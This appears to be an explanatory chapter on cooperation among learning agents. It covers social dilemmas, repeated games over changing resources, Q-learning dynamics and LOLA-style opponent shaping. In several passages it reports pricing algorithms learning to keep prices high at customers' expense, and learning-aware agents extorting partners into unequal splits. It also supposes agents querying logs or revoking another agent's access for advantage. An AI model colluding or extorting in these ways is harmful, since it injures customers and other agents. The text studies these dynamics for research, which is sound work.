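### Doubt about whether interests conflict

Orzan and colleagues trained ten reinforcement learners to play a game in pairs. Each agent had four coins and could keep them all or contribute them all. The game multiplied the contributions by a factor f and divided the result equally between the two agents. The game is a social dilemma when f is between 1 and 2. When f is above 2, an agent does better by contributing, whatever the other does, because its share of the return on its own coins is more than it put in. When f is below 1, contributing reduces the pair's total.

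The agents trained on values of f between 0.5 and 3.5. When their observations of f included random error with a standard deviation of 2, their contribution rate fell from 98 to 40 percent at f = 3.5 and from 78 to 16 percent at f = 1.5.

The fall at f = 1.5 is not very surprising, because self-interested agents should defect there, and simpler learners did so even without uncertainty. Orzan and colleagues suspect that training on more favourable games had raised cooperation in this one. The fall at f = 3.5 is more worrying, because the agents' interests did not conflict and they still failed to contribute. An agent that made the best use of its noisy reading would contribute whenever it read a value above 2, which would happen 77 percent of the time. The noise therefore explains only part of the fall, and the rest must come from how the agents learned.

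A reputation system raised contributions under uncertainty to 65 percent at f = 3.5 and 33 percent at f = 1.5. Rewarding agents mainly for what they would earn against a copy of themselves worked better, with rates of 78 and 45 percent. But it also raised contributions from 9 to 31 percent at f = 0.5, where contributing is wasteful, so to some extent it made the agents more willing to contribute regardless of the benefit.

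Barfuss and Mann found that this kind of doubt can also help. Suppose, for example, that in half of all rounds, chosen at random, players of the donation game each get a bonus of 3 if both cooperate. In a bonus round, cooperating with a cooperator earns 5 and defecting earns 3, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. Players who know which rounds have the bonus can cooperate in those and defect in the rest, for an average of 2.5. If neither player can tell, cooperating with a cooperator earns 3.5 on average and defecting earns 3, so they can sustain cooperation in every round and earn 3.5 each.

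If only one player can tell which rounds are ordinary, it defects in those rounds and averages 4. The other player still does best by cooperating in every round, but averages only 2.

Barfuss and Mann's learning agents showed the same pattern when they received a noisy signal of whether they were playing a Prisoner's Dilemma or a game in which mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. A little noise lowered their rewards. When both agents' signals were noisy enough, cooperating in both games became a stable outcome, although some pairs still ended up defecting. When only one agent's signal was noisy, the better-informed agent exploited the other. Game theorists already knew that ignorance could create cooperative equilibria, and the simulation shows that simple learners can reach them.

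Ignorance is hard to preserve even when it benefits both players. In the bonus game, a player that finds out which rounds have the bonus raises its average from 3.5 to 4 if the other stays ignorant, and from 2 to 2.5 if the other already knows. Both therefore have an incentive to find out, but if both do, each averages 2.5 instead of 3.5. This makes finding out a form of defection in a social dilemma. The incentive may be particularly strong for AI agents that can easily query logs or run tests. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to control who gets the information.

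### Why uncertainty isn't simply a condition for cooperation

People cooperate readily when they see every move and know where the threshold is, so cooperation doesn't require uncertainty about the environment, and adding uncertainty doesn't reliably help. Uncertainty hurts when it weakens the link between defecting and suffering the consequences. Errors lead to some cooperators being punished and some defectors escaping punishment, while an uncertain threshold makes any one contribution unlikely to matter. Uncertainty helps when it hides a safe opportunity to defect, such as the last round or a round without a bonus.

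The same uncertainty can both help and hurt cooperation. If a company hides the load on a shared server, its agents can't tell when the server has room for wasteful requests, which may make them more careful. But they also can't tell whether another agent is overusing the server, or how close the server is to failing.

The conjecture about the four conditions would therefore have to specify what the agents don't know and whether they are all equally ignorant of it. A more plausible version is that cooperation is easier when no agent can tell beforehand which defections will go unpunished, but all can tell afterwards who defected.

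## Repeated play over a resource that changes

The simplest game that combines repeated play with a changing resource has two players and two states, rich and poor. Each round is a donation game in which cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c. It gives the other player a benefit of bA when the resource is rich and a smaller benefit, bB, when it is poor. The resource will be rich in the next round if both players cooperate and poor if either defects. Two agents that share a code repository could be in this position. Documenting a change takes the same effort at any time, but it helps the other agent more when the rest of the repository is in good order.

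Hilbe and colleagues used this game for the simulations described in the first section, and Geng and colleagues derived two thresholds for it. Both benefits are larger than c, so either state would be a social dilemma if the players met only once.

### Abandoning or repairing a poor resource

Suppose both players cooperate while the resource is rich and defect while it is poor. A player that defects in the rich state collects bA. From then on the resource is poor, both players defect and each earns 0. Cooperating all along is worth (bA − c)/(1 − δ), which is more than bA when

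δ > c/bA.

This is the grim trigger condition again. The players don't need to remember anyone's moves, because they can tell from a poor resource that someone defected. One accident still ends cooperation for good, however. A single round of joint cooperation would make the resource rich again, but neither player can bring that about alone.

Now suppose both players cooperate in every round, whatever the state. In an ordinary repeated game this is never an equilibrium, because defectors go unpunished. Here a player that defects once saves c, and the resource is poor in the next round. Both players cooperate in that round, so the resource recovers and everything continues as before. The defection has cost the player bA − bB, one round later. Cooperating is therefore better when

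δ(bA − bB) > c, which simplifies to δ > c/(bA − bB).

The same condition applies when the resource is already poor, because a player that defects in that state saves c but delays the recovery by a round.

With c = 1, bA = 3 and bB = 1.5, δ must be above 2/3. With bB = 2.5, no δ is high enough, since a loss of 0.5 tomorrow can't outweigh a saving of 1 today. So damage to the resource can replace punishment by the other player, but only if a defection does enough damage.

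The countries in the fish war also respond only to the state of the resource, but they overfish however patient they are. Unlike a player in the two-state game, a country can always catch slightly more. At the level that would be best for both countries, the gain from a slightly larger catch exceeds that country's own share of the damage. In the two-state game, a player can only cooperate or defect, and a player that defects loses the whole difference between a rich and a poor resource.

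Constant defection is still an equilibrium, because a player who cooperates while the other always defects loses c and does not restore the resource. Patient players in this game therefore have a coordination problem, much as the students did when they knew exactly how many chips would prevent a loss.

### Combining damage with reciprocity

Players can also react to each other's moves. Suppose both use win-stay, lose-shift, so that a one-sided defection leads to one round of mutual defection. A player that defects saves c. In the next round it earns 0 instead of bA − c. In the round after that both cooperate, but the resource is still poor, so the player earns bB − c instead of bA − c. Cooperating is better when

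δ(bA − c) + δ²(bA − bB) > c.

Hilbe and colleagues describe this as losing out twice, once through the partner's reaction and once through the poorer resource. The table shows the value δ must exceed for each strategy when c = 1.

| Benefit | Defect forever after any defection | Win-stay, lose-shift | Always cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 | Impossible |
| 3, falling to 2.5 | 0.33 | 0.45 | Impossible |
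| 3, falling to 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Fixed at 2 | 0.50 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 2, falling to 1.2 | 0.50 | 0.66 | Impossible |

The last row has the payoffs from the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues. With the benefit fixed at 2, win-stay, lose-shift fails at any δ. A fall in the benefit from 2 to 1.2 is also too small to deter defection if the partner doesn't react. The partner's reaction and the poorer resource, which come from two of the four conditions, together deter defection once δ is above about 0.66.

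This holds only for forgiving strategies, since grim trigger works when δ is above 0.5 with or without a changing resource. Forgiveness is valuable because players make mistakes. The simulated players made the wrong move about once in a thousand times. When δ was between 0.9 and 0.99, Hilbe and colleagues found substantial cooperation even with a fixed benefit, mostly through grim trigger, because most games ended before anyone made a mistake. In longer games a mistake became likely, and cooperation survived only where the resource could change.

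It also matters which behaviour damages the resource. The number of cooperators can determine whether the next state is rich or poor in eight ways. In six of them, the simulated players spent most of their time in the rich state, but they cooperated in only two, both of which had mutual cooperation leading to the rich state and mutual defection to the poor one. The effect of a one-sided defection on the resource made little difference, because under win-stay, lose-shift both players defect in the next round and so don't produce the benefit of cooperation, whatever its size.

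### How fast damage arrives and heals

In another simulation by Hilbe and colleagues, groups of four played a public goods game, which multiplies the players' contributions and divides the result equally among them. The multiplier was 1.6 after a round in which everyone contributed. If it fell to 1 as soon as one player defected, the cooperation rate was 90 percent. The rate was 77 percent if the multiplier fell step by step with each additional defector, 68 percent if it fell only after everyone had defected, and 15 percent if it never fell.

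The players with the most robust resource also earned the least, averaging 0.09 per round, compared with 0.54 for players whose resource degraded immediately. Yet the robust resource's multiplier was at least as high in every state. An operator that protects a shared service from the effects of misuse might therefore remove one of the agents' reasons for restraint.

Slow recovery increases the loss from a first defection, but it can also remove the incentive to repair a poor resource. Suppose mutual cooperation restores a poor resource only with probability q, with bA = 3, bB = 1.5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. A player that always cooperates expects to lose 1.35 if a rich resource is damaged when q = 1, and about 4.8 when q = 0.2. But once the resource is poor, cooperating gives only a chance of recovery. When q = 0.2, that chance is worth about 0.96, which is less than the cost of 1, so the players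 stop repairing the resource. They keep repairing it only if q is above 22 percent.

Hilbe and colleagues likewise found that average payoffs peaked at an intermediate speed of recovery, in a game with benefits of 1.9 and 1.4. This was partly because a cheating strategy did well against win-stay, lose-shift players when recovery was quick. The strategy helped restore the resource, took the high benefit without giving anything back, went through a round of mutual defection and then repeated the cycle.

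Luck weakens the threat of damage. If the resource is rich with probability p after mutual cooperation and p′ after a defection, the condition for always cooperating becomes

δ(p − p′)(bA − bB) > c.

Suppose bad luck spoils the resource in 10 percent of rounds after mutual cooperation, and good luck saves it in 20 percent of rounds after a defection. With benefits of 3 and 1.5, the threshold for δ rises from 0.67 to 0.95. Noise causes the same problem for reciprocity.

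### Larger groups

Geng and colleagues extend the two-state game to groups of k agents that play a public goods game. The multiplier is rA when the resource is rich and rB when it is poor. The chance that a rich resource turns poor equals the share of agents that defect, and a poor one recovers only if everyone cooperates.

An agent that defects in the rich state saves its contribution c but loses its share of the return on it, so it gains c(1 − rA/k). It also adds 1/k to the chance of a poor resource next round, which would cost it c(rA − rB). If all agents cooperate in both states, defecting doesn't pay when

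1 − rA/k < δ(rA − rB)/k, which simplifies to k < rA + δ(rA − rB).

The agents must also be willing to repair a poor resource. A single defector is certain to block its recovery, so repairing is worthwhile in a group of any size if δ(rA − rB) is at least 1. If δ(rA − rB) is less than 1, this requirement sets a separate limit on group size.

With rA = 4 and rB = 1.5, the limit on group size is 5.25 at δ = 0.5 and 6.25 at δ = 0.9, so full cooperation is possible in groups of up to five and six agents, respectively. In groups smaller than four, there is no dilemma in the rich state, because an agent's share of the return more than covers its contribution. The changing resource thus adds very little room for cooperation, and greater patience can't add much more, since the limit never rises above 6.5.

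If the agents instead give up on a poor resource, a defector risks losing all future cooperation. The limit becomes

k < rA + δ(rA − 1)/(1 − δ),

which grows without bound as δ approaches 1.

| δ | Largest group that cooperates in both states | Largest group that cooperates only in the rich state |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 30 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 300 |

One mistake can permanently end cooperation in a group of 300 that relies on this threat. Slower recovery of the resource is a milder way to support larger groups. If full cooperation restores a poor resource only 20 percent of the time, the formula by Geng and colleagues allows twelve agents at δ = 0.9 instead of six.

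The limit is low mainly because each agent has so little effect on the resource. If one defection were always enough to make the resource poor, then with the same multipliers and δ = 0.9, a defector would gain less than c and lose 2.25c, so full cooperation could be an equilibrium in a group of any size. But mistakes also limit group size. If each agent makes the wrong move 1 percent of the time, then in a group of 100 some other agent will make the resource poor in 63 percent of rounds. An agent's own restraint then matters too rarely to be worthwhile, and the limit is a little over 80 agents.

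### A folk theorem with states

Prajit Dutta's *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* (1995) extends the folk theorems to games with a state that players' actions can change. The players see the state and all past moves. Dutta's result requires two things to be the same from every starting state: the set of long-run average payoffs the players can reach together, and the lowest long-run average to which the others can hold each player. The set of reachable payoffs must also have as many dimensions as there are players, the condition that Fudenberg and Maskin use for larger groups. Under these conditions, for any reachable combination of average payoffs that gives every player more than this lowest level, there is a subgame perfect equilibrium with payoffs as close to that combination as one likes, if δ is close enough to 1.

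The two-state game meets all three conditions. The players can move the resource from either state to the other, and a player whose partner always defects can average no more than 0 wherever the game starts. The players can also share the gains in different proportions. Very patient players can therefore sustain full cooperation, but also many unequal arrangements, as they can when the resource never changes.

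The theorem can fail when a change is irreversible. Hilbe and colleagues describe a game that begins as an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma and stays one as long as both players make the same choice. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector receives b and the other player loses c in every later round, whatever either of them does. With b = 3 and c = 1, mutual cooperation gives each player 2 per round forever, but a player who defects while the other cooperates receives 3 per round forever. Both players therefore defect from the start, however patient they are.

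The threats of punishment that the folk theorems rely on don't work here, because one defection leaves the victim unable to punish. An AI agent that could permanently revoke another agent's access to a shared account would have a similar incentive to act first.

### The risk of collapse

Irreversible damage can also support cooperation if it hurts the agent that causes it. Suppose two players have b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, and each round with a defection has a chance q of destroying the resource, after which nobody earns anything. Two cooperators can each expect 20 in total. Defecting saves 1 but risks losing a future worth 18, so cooperating is better once q is above about 6 percent. Dutta's theorem doesn't cover this game, because the achievable payoffs depend on whether the resource has already collapsed. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, and it doesn't require either player to monitor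 the other.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated a similar game with b = 2 and δ = 0.999. The players cooperated more as q rose, but their payoffs were highest when q was small, because accidental defections could also end the game.

Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020), in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, studied groups that risk a collapse from which they may recover. Whatever the others do, a player does best by defecting in a tragedy and by cooperating in what they call a comedy. A coordination game lies between the two, with each player wanting to cooperate only if enough others will. They found that when a collapse would be severe enough and is distant enough in time, caring more about the future can turn a tragedy into a coordination game or even a comedy.

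A two-player example shows how this can happen. Let b = 3 and c = 1, and suppose each defector adds 10 percentage points per round to the chance of a permanent collapse. After a collapse, each player loses 5 every round. The table gives a player's expected total from always cooperating and from always defecting.

| δ | Other cooperates: cooperate / defect | Other defects: cooperate / defect | Kind of game |
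|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 / 4.5 | −2.7 / −1.7 | Tragedy |
| 0.7 | 6.7 / 5.0 | −5.9 / −5.3 | Coordination |
| 0.9 | 20.0 / −7.9 | −28.9 / −32.1 | Comedy |

At δ = 0.9 a player cooperates even with a constant defector, because halving the risk of collapse is worth more than what the player gives up by cooperating. If players earned nothing after a collapse instead of continuing to lose, they would never gain by cooperating with a constant defector, however patient they were. Barfuss and colleagues also find cases where even strong concern for the future doesn't produce a comedy.

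In the coordination game, a player that doubts the collapse is real will defect, and a partner that knows about these doubts should defect too. Barfuss and colleagues think their results help explain why polarized beliefs about human-caused climate change can threaten international agreements.

They also find that in large groups, the severity needed to change the kind of game settles at a fixed amount per actor and no longer depends on how productive contributions are. This makes sense if each actor's share of the return on its own contribution becomes negligible as the group grows.

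A risk that the agents can't influence works against cooperation. If the resource has a chance h of disappearing each round whatever they do, their effective δ falls to δ(1 − h). In the two-state game with benefits of 3 and 1.5, a δ of 0.9 is enough for players to cooperate in both states, but a background risk of 30 percent per round lowers it to 0.63, below the threshold of 2/3.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) argues that a higher risk of human extinction makes people discount the future more, which weakens their incentive to invest in preventing it. Whether danger encourages restraint therefore depends on how much an agent's own choices can reduce the danger. For example, an agent has little reason to look after a shared service if the service's owner will probably shut it down next month whatever the agent does.

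### Removing one condition at a time

The table starts from the two-state game with c = 1, bA = 3, bB = 1.5 and δ = 0.9. Results marked "proved" follow from the rules of the game, while those marked "inferred" carry over a finding from a different model or experiment.

| What changes | What happens | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Always cooperating and win-stay, lose-shift are equilibria, and so is constant defection | Proved |
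| **Repetition:** each agent uses the resource for one round and leaves | Everyone defects, since a poor resource harms only those who come later | Proved |
| **Repetition:** many agents share one resource and change partners every round | Cooperation becomes harder as the number of users grows | Inferred from the group game |
| **Shared state:** the benefit stays at 3 | Always cooperating fails, but cooperation backed by punishment survives | Proved |
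| **Patience:** δ falls below 2/3 | Always cooperating fails, but cooperation backed by punishment survives | Proved |
| **Patience:** δ falls below 1/3 | No equilibrium includes any cooperation | Proved |
| **Patience:** a successor with other goals may take over | The same as a lower δ | Inferred |
| **Certainty:** the agents can't see the state | Always cooperating is still an equilibrium, since it doesn't depend on the state | Proved |
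| **Certainty:** luck affects the resource, as in the example above | Always cooperating needs a δ above 0.95 | Proved |
| **Certainty:** nobody knows how much misuse the resource can take | Cooperation probably falls sharply | Inferred from threshold experiments with people |
| **Certainty:** everyone learns which round is the last | Cooperation unravels from the end | Proved |

Hiding the state may still make agents cooperate more or less often, as it did in the simulations by Kleshnina and colleagues. Learning when the last round will be is the only change in the table that adds certainty, and it does more harm than hiding the state.

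Only repetition and patience are always necessary here. Whether the shared state is also needed depends on the payoffs. Win-stay, lose-shift works without help from the resource when the benefit is 3, but it would not work with a fixed benefit of 2. The proved entries concern only which outcomes can be equilibria, and constant defection is an equilibrium in every version of the game.

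## What reinforcement learners learn

The calculations so far show whether a player would gain by abandoning a strategy that everyone already uses. An independent learner starts without a strategy and has to discover by trial and error that cooperation brings higher rewards, while the other agent's behaviour keeps changing. Two learners can therefore settle into constant defection even when patient players could sustain cooperation and both be better off.

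### One update in the donation game

Q-learning is the standard name for learning from running estimates of each action's value, as described in the first section. Suppose a Q-learner remembers what both players did in the previous round. There are four such situations and two actions in each, so it keeps eight estimates. After every round it updates the estimate for the action it has just taken:

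new estimate = old estimate + α × (payoff + δ × best estimate in the next situation − old estimate)

The learning rate, α, determines how far one round can move an estimate. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, α = 0.1 and all estimates start at 0. If the other player cooperates, cooperating pays 2 and raises its estimate to 0.2, while defecting pays 3 and raises its estimate to 0.3. If the other player defects, cooperating pays −1 and lowers its estimate to −0.1, while defecting pays 0 and leaves its estimate at 0. Defecting therefore gets the higher estimate whichever action the other player takes.

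The δ term could in principle correct this, but early in training, cooperating doesn't improve later payoffs. Both learners begin by choosing mostly at random, and a partner that chooses at random doesn't react to what the learner does. At δ = 0.9, the estimates against such a partner move towards 15 for defecting and 14 for cooperating. Once both learners defect, the estimates move towards 0 and −1. The gap in both cases is 1, the payoff a learner gives up by cooperating once.

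If both learners arrived at win-stay, lose-shift, the gap would reverse. After a round of mutual cooperation, cooperating again would be worth 20 and defecting 19.2. But this strategy requires both players to cooperate after a round of mutual defection. A learner that tries this alone loses 1 and lowers its estimate for the action it needs to learn, so the two learners have to change at about the same time.

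### Where learners can settle

Geng and colleagues use a best-response test to find the strategies on which learners can settle. They fix one action for each agent in every situation and calculate what each available action would then be worth. If the fixed action is strictly the best in every situation, small errors in the agents' estimates disappear and the strategy is stable. If another action is better in any situation, learning can't settle on that strategy. They prove this for Q-learning and show that the same test works for actor-critic learning, which stores a policy separately from its estimates of value.

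A player that remembers one round has 16 possible strategies. When both agents use the same one and rarely explore, only always defecting, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift can pass the test. Always defecting passes at any δ. The other two have the thresholds derived earlier, which change when agents explore more. With b = 3 and c = 1, the formulas that Geng and colleagues derive give these ranges:

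| Share of moves chosen at random | Grim trigger is stable for | Win-stay, lose-shift is stable for |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | δ between 0.34 and 0.995 | δ above 0.51 |
| 5% | δ between 0.36 and 0.98 | δ above 0.57 |
| 10% | δ between 0.39 and 0.97 | δ above 0.65 |
| 20% | δ between 0.46 and 0.96 | δ above 0.89 |

Grim trigger lasts only up to a certain level of patience, because very patient agents stop carrying out the punishment. Agents with a one-round memory resume cooperation whenever both happen to cooperate in the same round. Suppose δ is 0.99 and agents choose 5 percent of their moves at random. While both are punishing, each has a 2.5 percent chance of cooperating by accident. An agent that cooperates deliberately loses 1, but gains about 53 if its partner cooperates by accident and cooperation restarts. The chance of that gain outweighs the loss, so the agent abandons grim trigger.

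The simulations used b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.999, and exploration fell from 100 percent of moves to 1 percent. The learners first preferred defection, then moved to win-stay, lose-shift. They couldn't have settled on grim trigger, because with these payoffs and 1 percent exploration it is unstable once δ exceeds about 0.985.

Learners also moved away from defection in other settings with the same δ. In a population of 100 whose members could usually see one another's reputations, they learned to cooperate with partners in good standing. When the benefit was 5 in a rich state and 2 in a poor one, they learned to cooperate in both. In games with a changing public good, groups of three learned to cooperate, and larger groups did so less often. These conditions strongly favour cooperation, since a δ of 0.999 corresponds to games that last 1,000 rounds on average. The simulations show that learners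 can reach cooperation, but they don't show that learners usually will at the lowest δ for which cooperation is stable.

Geng and colleagues also let agents choose among 100 ready-made strategies instead of single moves. Each strategy had one probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and another after the partner defected. The population went from always defecting to tit-for-tat, and then to a generous version that forgives about a quarter of defections. It then cycled between generous tit-for-tat, unconditional cooperation and a strategy that does the opposite of what its partner last did. Cooperation stayed close to 100 percent throughout the cycle. Tit-for-tat therefore helped the population leave defection, even though tit-for-tat itself isn't stable.

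### Why small samples can help

An agent that has settled on defection needs some disturbance to leave it, such as chance variation in the rounds it learns from. Many learners collect a batch of rounds and update their estimates using the average. A small batch can be unrepresentative. For example, an agent may cooperate in a few rounds that happen to go well. The size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size, so halving them takes four times as many rounds per batch.

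Geng and colleagues varied batch size in a one-round Stag Hunt, a game in which each player does best to match the other. Two cooperators earned 4 each and two defectors earned 1 each. If only one player cooperated, that player earned 0 and the defector earned 2. Agents that started out defecting switched quickly to cooperation when batches were small but kept defecting when batches were large.

In this game, the same chance fluctuations rarely push agents from cooperation back to defection. Geng and colleagues estimate that the expected time to switch in either direction grows exponentially with batch size. With these payoffs and rare exploration, the exponent is 64 times larger for leaving cooperation than for leaving defection.

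The Stag Hunt isn't a social dilemma, so it is weaker evidence about the donation game. The public goods game with a changing state provides some support, because agents in fewer groups, which therefore collected fewer samples per update, reached cooperation sooner. Developers often prefer large batches because they make training steadier, but that steadiness could be a disadvantage for learners that begin by defecting.

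### Cooperation caused by too little exploration

Learners can also cooperate when they have no incentive to do so. Geng and colleagues show this with two Q-learners that play the one-round donation game many times but don't remember earlier rounds, so neither can reward or punish the other.

Suppose two learners both prefer cooperation. They rarely try defecting, so their estimates of its value rise slowly. When these estimates overtake those for cooperating, both learners switch to defection and their payoffs fall sharply. They now defect in almost every round, so their estimates for defecting fall quickly, while their estimates for cooperating barely change because they seldom try it. The estimates for cooperating are soon higher again, and both learners switch back.

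The learners can hover around this point indefinitely if they start with equal and sufficiently high estimates, and if the share of random moves is below

1 − √(c/b).

For b = 3 and c = 1, this is about 42 percent. If agents choose 10 percent of their moves at random, they prefer cooperation about 97 percent of the time, although either would earn 1 more per round by defecting. With more exploration, the agents update both estimates at similar rates, and the false cooperation disappears.

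This complicates any test of the four conditions. An experimenter could remove repetition, find that cooperation continues and conclude that repetition was unnecessary, when the agents hadn't explored enough to learn that defecting earns a higher reward. Increasing exploration or calculating each agent's best response directly can reveal this mistake.

### How learners compare with people

Kasberger and colleagues had Q-learners play the kinds of repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that people have played in experiments. Each player earned 25 for mutual defection and 32, 40 or 48 for mutual cooperation, while a lone defector earned 50 and a lone cooperator 12. The values of δ ranged from 0.5 to 0.95, and the learners remembered one, two or three rounds. For each combination, the researchers trained 1,000 pairs until their strategies stopped changing and then measured how much the pairs cooperated.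 They also recruited 240 people to play games that earlier laboratory studies had not covered.

Mostly the same conditions favoured cooperation in both groups. The learners never cooperated in the game where grim trigger could not be an equilibrium, and they cooperated very little in games where it was an equilibrium but not risk dominant. They cooperated more when δ and the reward for mutual cooperation were higher, with one exception. In the main experiment, their average cooperation rate stayed below 60 percent even in the most favourable games. Giving the learners a longer memory made little difference.

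People cooperated more than these learners in every game, although some of the differences could have been due to chance. The gap was largest when δ was 0.75 and mutual cooperation paid 40. In that game, people cooperated about 60 percent of the time and the learners less than 3 percent, even though cooperation was risk dominant.

The learners also cooperated in different ways from people. In the new laboratory games, versions of tit-for-tat and grim trigger made up between 83 and 95 percent of people's strategies. The learners sometimes used tit-for-tat but almost never grim trigger. They often used win-stay, lose-shift, which is rare among people, and a strategy that cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Kasberger and colleagues had not seen this last strategy documented before.

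Two players using this last strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the donation game they would average 1 per round. Either could defect in a cooperative round, earn 3 instead of 2 and continue the cycle, so the strategy is not an equilibrium. Kasberger and colleagues explain how it can arise anyway. When two learners keep defecting, their estimates of the value of defecting may fall below their estimates for cooperating, which they have barely tested. If both switch at about the same time, each receives a good payoff and learns to cooperate after mutual defection. Exploration may then end before either discovers that it could exploit the other.

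This alternating strategy became so common at the highest reward that raising δ from 0.9 to 0.95 lowered cooperation. More exploration made the strategy rarer, and win-stay, lose-shift became the most common in the games most favourable to cooperation. That fits the best-response test, which win-stay, lose-shift can pass but the alternating strategy can't.

More thorough exploration removes some false cooperation, but it doesn't ensure that learners find genuine cooperation. Kasberger and colleagues increased the number of times learners would test each estimate by chance from 20 to 1,000. When δ was 0.95 and mutual cooperation paid 40 or 48, the learners then cooperated more than people, by between 2 and 14 percentage points. When δ was 0.9 and mutual cooperation paid 40, people still cooperated more, by about 60 percentage points, although cooperation was both an equilibrium and risk dominant.

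### Pricing algorithms

In the best-known experiment with learning agents in repeated games, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had Q-learners set prices for competing firms (*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, 2020). Keeping prices high is cooperation between the firms at their customers' expense, like the fishers' pact in the first section.

In the main setup, programs set prices for two firms, repeatedly choosing among 15 options. Each program remembered both firms' last prices and had a discount factor δ of 0.95. The programs couldn't communicate, and they gradually stopped exploring. They consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the high level. The researchers interpreted this as punishment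 followed by renewed cooperation.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 new pairs of programs in the same market and confirmed both the high prices and the reaction to a price cut. The average price was about two-thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then switched off learning and examined what the programs would do in situations that had not arisen during normal play.

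In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also lowered its price after a forced price increase. This alone doesn't rule out punishment, since a punishment rule can respond to any departure from an agreed path. A player using win-stay, lose-shift likewise defects after its own accidental defection as well as after its partner's. But when the programs faced a grim-trigger opponent that started out cooperating, 77 percent undercut it within four periods and never returned to cooperation.

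The strongest evidence against the punishment interpretation comes from calculating the best response to each program. A one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92 percent of pairs, as the original account predicts. However, a firm that planned a sequence of prices around its rival's reactions could raise its discounted profit by an average of 17.5 percent. Both programs were already playing a best response in only one pair. High prices therefore persisted mainly because the programs had stopped exploring before they found the more profitable sequences.

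That main experiment stopped training after a fixed number of steps. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also trained five pairs until their strategies stabilised, as Calvano and colleagues had done, and the average gain was still 10.4 percent. Five pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that incomplete training explains only part of the opportunity.

The cooperation also depended on which programs trained together. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired programs from different training runs, 80 percent of the price increase above the competitive level disappeared. Calvano and colleagues had earlier rematched programs but let them keep learning, and the firms' gain in profit fell similarly, from 85 to about 20 percent of the maximum, before partly recovering. So a new partner disrupts cooperation, but two programs that keep interacting may be able to establish it again.

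Giving the learners more finely spaced prices to choose from made high prices less likely. In new training runs with the same number of steps, the average price was 64 percent of the way to the monopoly price when there were 15 possible prices, but only 23 percent when there were 200. With more possible prices, the same amount of exploration tests each one fewer times.

Economists distinguish between collusion sustained by punishment and high prices that persist because the programs haven't found a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) follows an earlier paper by Calvano and colleagues in calling the first "genuine" and the second "spurious". It also proves that Q-learners can become locked into high prices, and it classes this lock-in as spurious. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) identifies three features that help memoryless learners reach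 high prices without punishment: they explore little, update only the actions they choose, and often choose the same action as each other. The same features produced false cooperation in the one-round donation game.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes a study in which Q-learners with enough exploration did not collude at all. It also notes that there is little evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices. Results about Q-learning may therefore have limited relevance to real markets.

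Newer algorithms can learn much faster. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used soft actor-critic, a method in which neural networks choose from a continuous range of prices and learn about nearby prices at the same time. This method could reach high prices within about 50,000 periods, compared with roughly a million for Q-learning. Still, 50,000 periods is about six years if prices change hourly.

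In 36 percent of Frick's simulations, the learned punishments made one-period price changes unprofitable, which is evidence that more capable learners sometimes discover real deterrence. But most of the Q-learning pairs also passed this kind of test before Lopes de Moraes and De Losso considered longer plans. Even where one-period price changes were profitable, the gain was typically only hundredths of a percent. Gains that small would be hard for an algorithm to detect, which could help high prices last without any punishment.

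### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

An independent learner treats its partner as part of the environment, so it does not account for one benefit of cooperating, which is that its behaviour can change what the partner learns.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and q after its partner defected. Each time the partner cooperates, it pays c and raises its chance of receiving b in the next round by p − q. An ordinary learner facing this agent should come to cooperate when

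δb(p − q) > c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, p must exceed q by more than 0.37. An agent that understood this could keep the gap large enough to teach its partner to cooperate, but an independent learner cannot take into account how its behavior will affect what its partner learns.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called LOLA in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). A LOLA agent predicts how its partner's next learning step would change if the agent adjusted its own strategy. It then chooses the adjustment that would give it the highest payoff after that step. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat and cooperated, while independent learners ended up defecting.

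LOLA relies on a model of how the partner learns. The basic version assumes that the partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when two LOLA agents meet. It also predicts the partner's learning only a short way ahead, although the partner's behaviour may change over many updates.

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues addressed these problems in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024). Their method treats a long series of games, including the partner's updates between them, as a single task. The agent receives credit for how its early actions affect the partner's later behaviour, so it can learn to influence the partner without directly calculating the partner's learning step. It uses a sequence model, a neural network that processes a long history, to recognise how the partner is changing.

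They explain cooperation as growing out of extortion. A learning-aware agent can teach an ordinary learner to accept an unequal split, much like the extortioner in the section on long-lived goals. When two learning-aware agents try this on each other, each has an incentive to make the other less extortionate, and this mutual pressure can lead them to cooperate. Awareness of a partner's learning therefore doesn't guarantee fairness, because the outcome depends on whether the partner can influence the agent in return.

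Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found that agents could acquire this ability without a special learning rule. They trained sequence models with standard reinforcement learning against a varied set of partners. Since the agents didn't know whom they would meet, they learned to infer who their partner was from its moves and adapt within the same game. This rapid adaptation plays the role of learning, and other agents can influence it.

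Training with varied partners may therefore achieve some of what LOLA achieves with an explicit model. It should also make an agent less likely to learn a habit that works only with one training partner, as the pricing programs did. But the approach still relies on repeated interaction, and it also requires agents to remember enough of the current game to recognise their partners and tell how they will respond.

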